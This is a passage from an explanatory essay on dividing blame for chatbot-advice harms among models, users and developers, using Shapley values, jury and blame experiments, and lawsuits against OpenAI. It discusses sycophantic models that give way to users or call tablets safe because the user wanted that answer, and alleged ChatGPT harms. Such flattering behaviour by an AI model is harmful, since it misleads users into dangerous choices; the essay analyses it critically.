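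In another test, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. Qi and colleagues measured the agreement between the new grades and the official ones at 0.478, where 1 is perfect agreement, and subtracted that from 1 to get a blameworthiness of 0.522. But the official grades came from human graders, so any disagreement counts against the new system, even where GPT-4's grade was better.

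Qi and colleagues object that Shapley values give more blame to agents who contribute more to a task. They cite a paper about a different use of Shapley values, measuring which inputs matter most to a machine-learning model's predictions. The objection doesn't apply to the four-condition example, which divides extra errors, not the amount of work. A model could write nearly all of the conversation and get no blame if it met its standard. The objection is more relevant to Mu and Najib's method, where an agent that could have helped more gets more of the blame.

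Their other objection is that these methods use the actual probabilities of each outcome, while responsibility should depend on what an agent ought to have known. This is a good point about blame. If a manufacturer added acetaminophen to a flu medicine last week, a chatbot may have had no way of knowing. But researchers could still use a Shapley value if they calculated it from the probabilities that each side should have assigned.

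The framework fits conversations poorly, because the user always makes the final decision and it is unclear what would count as a flag. If passing the decision to the user counts, every case is flagged, and a flu patient who would have taken the tablets anyway is responsible for an inevitable error. If a flag has to be an explicit warning, such as advice to ask a pharmacist, the model gave none, and the AI and its designers are responsible instead.

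Comparing the system with people alone also hides most of the harm from sycophancy. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the user made 40 errors alone and 29.5 with the model that gave way half the time, so this comparison puts the model's blameworthiness at zero.

The definition of blameworthiness allows any alternative, so researchers can use a better comparison. Compared with the same model giving its independent answers, which led to 19 errors, the agreeable model has a blameworthiness of 10.5 points. An error would then be avoidable if the user would have answered correctly after hearing the independent answer. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as a warning. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extended the framework to sequences of decisions, which most conversations involve.

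### How people assign blame

Experiments on blame show what people think is fair, and some of those people will serve on juries. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked people in Britain and the United States to judge stories about hacking bank accounts to make money. The stories varied in who gave the instruction and who did the hacking. Participants rated each side's blame separately, on a scale from 0 to 100.

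| Story | Blame on the human | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human orders the hacking, AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks for money, AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI orders the hacking, human does it | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks for money, human decides to hack | 94 | 25 |

The story in which a human follows the AI's order is the closest to a person acting on a chatbot's bad advice. People blamed the human more, but they also put considerable blame on the AI. They might blame the flu patient much less than the human in the story, because the patient is making an honest mistake, whereas everyone knows that hacking bank accounts is wrong.

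In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway. In the other, the company never ran the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both. They rated the user as less of a cause than in the earlier stories, but their ratings of the AI barely changed. Because each party had a separate scale, participants could blame the developer without blaming the user less. So people's judgement of a user may depend on whether anyone mentions the developer.

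People who follow bad advice get only a little leniency. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), 633 Americans could spend up to 20 points of their own to punish people who had kept money for themselves instead of letting it go to an environmental cause. They spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing someone who had received no advice and 4.3 on someone who had followed advice to be selfish. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made no difference to the punishment. On a scale from 0 (the decision-maker is fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser is), the average rating for someone who followed selfish advice was 38 with a human adviser and 36 with an AI.

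People also blame users for how they use a chatbot. In interviews for *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), people who saw an AI behave badly often faulted the human for not understanding its limits. The more experienced users frequently blamed poor prompting. Others held the programmer responsible.

### When the AI cannot share the blame

Under American law, an AI system can't be at fault, so any blame that jurors would give it has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where that blame goes. They had 199 mock jurors divide the fault in two of four invented cases among the victim, the AI's user, the company behind the AI, and the AI itself. Of the jurors whose answers passed an attention check, 36% put some fault on the AI. Those jurors then had to divide the fault again without the AI.

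One juror originally gave 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but later gave 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. Moving the AI's share to the company would have raised the company's share to 55%. Dividing it among the other three in proportion to their original shares would have given the victim about 12%, the company 47% and the user 41%.

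Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". Assuming that the company should take the AI's whole share, they found it in 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI. When they assumed instead that all shares should grow in proportion, they found it in 27% of those cases. Measured leakage therefore also depends on a reference standard.

Leakage can be expensive for someone who acted on a chatbot's advice, because that person is often both the user and the victim. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the main American rules with a $100,000 injury. A victim who is 1% at fault recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence. Many states use a compromise, in which victims lose all compensation only if their share of the fault reaches about half.

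Suppose a court used the Shapley shares from the four-condition example, which assign the user 16 of the 30 points, or 53%. The user would recover about $47,000 of a $100,000 loss under comparative negligence and nothing under a 50% rule. If the court considered it reasonable to accept a confident reply, the user would recover the full amount. Real courts don't calculate fault this way, since they also consider duties and foreseeable risks, but a small change in the standard they apply could similarly change how much the user recovers.

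The jurors were better at ranking the parties than at giving them precise shares of fault. They also answered whether each party had caused the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. When jurors answered yes to more of these questions for one party than for another, they gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons. When they answered yes to the same questions for two parties, the parties' shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time. A statement that the developer was more at fault than the user may therefore be more reliable than one that the developer was 60% at fault.

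The law can hold the company liable for the AI's share of an error. A court could treat the AI like an employee, whose share of liability passes to the employer. It could also treat the AI as a product and apply strict liability, which doesn't require proof that the company was careless. The European Union will do this for AI products released from 9 December 2026. One traditional argument for strict liability is that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers. This is a reason to make the company pay even if the customer made the bigger mistake, so it doesn't establish who is to blame.

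### Could developers use pair-level scores to blame users?

A developer could use the four-condition example to argue that its customers are the bigger problem, since they account for 16 points and its model for 14. It could also recruit unusually careful people for its tests and report an error rate of 18% instead of 40%. Nguyen and colleagues relate their results to Madeleine Clare Elish's "moral crumple zone", where the person closest to a system takes too much of the blame for its failures. Their jurors moved blame towards users and victims without any encouragement from a company.

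This is a serious objection to publishing a single score for the pair. It is much weaker if developers publish the error rate for each combination of model and user, along with how they chose the users. Readers could then see that the agreeing model doubles the errors of people who accept its replies, from 20% to 40%, and could apply their own standard. Recording how often people check each model's replies would also help, so that users don't look careless when the model discouraged them from checking.

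### Do model-only scores hold developers answerable for users' choices?

Testing only the model has the opposite problem. It can make developers answerable for mistakes that users would have made even after a clear warning. Such mistakes accounted for two-thirds of the expected harm in the earlier flu medicine calculation. Users also withhold information, as many did in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, and some keep pressing until the model agrees.

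The usual reply is that a developer can foresee how ordinary people will behave. Companies have records of millions of conversations, and Anthropic's analysis shows that users often push back when they ask for personal guidance. A developer can know that some patients will misread a label without knowing which ones. The foreseeability test that Nguyen and colleagues taught their jurors works the same way, since it concerns the harm that reasonable observers could expect from a kind of action, regardless of what the parties knew.

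How easily a developer can foresee a user's behaviour depends on the kind of behaviour, as two lawsuits against OpenAI show. In one, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the shooter planned. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes the other, in which the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive. It is much easier to foresee that someone who asks for a medication schedule will follow it than that a particular user will commit a murder. Participants in Carro and Lagnado's study thought that the developer was better able than the user to foresee the hacking, but Carro and Lagnado note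 that this may reflect the developer's general knowledge of what the AI could do rather than knowledge of the particular crime.

The developer should be held responsible for a foreseeable harm only if it also had a reasonable way to prevent it, because almost any misuse of a popular product is foreseeable. A developer can train a model to state a daily limit without making it less useful, but it can't make the model refuse every request that someone might misuse. If the model gives a clear warning and the patient takes the tablets anyway, the patient is mostly responsible. If the patient asks whether the tablets are safe and the model says yes because the patient seemed to want that answer, the developer can't fairly blame the patient for believing it.
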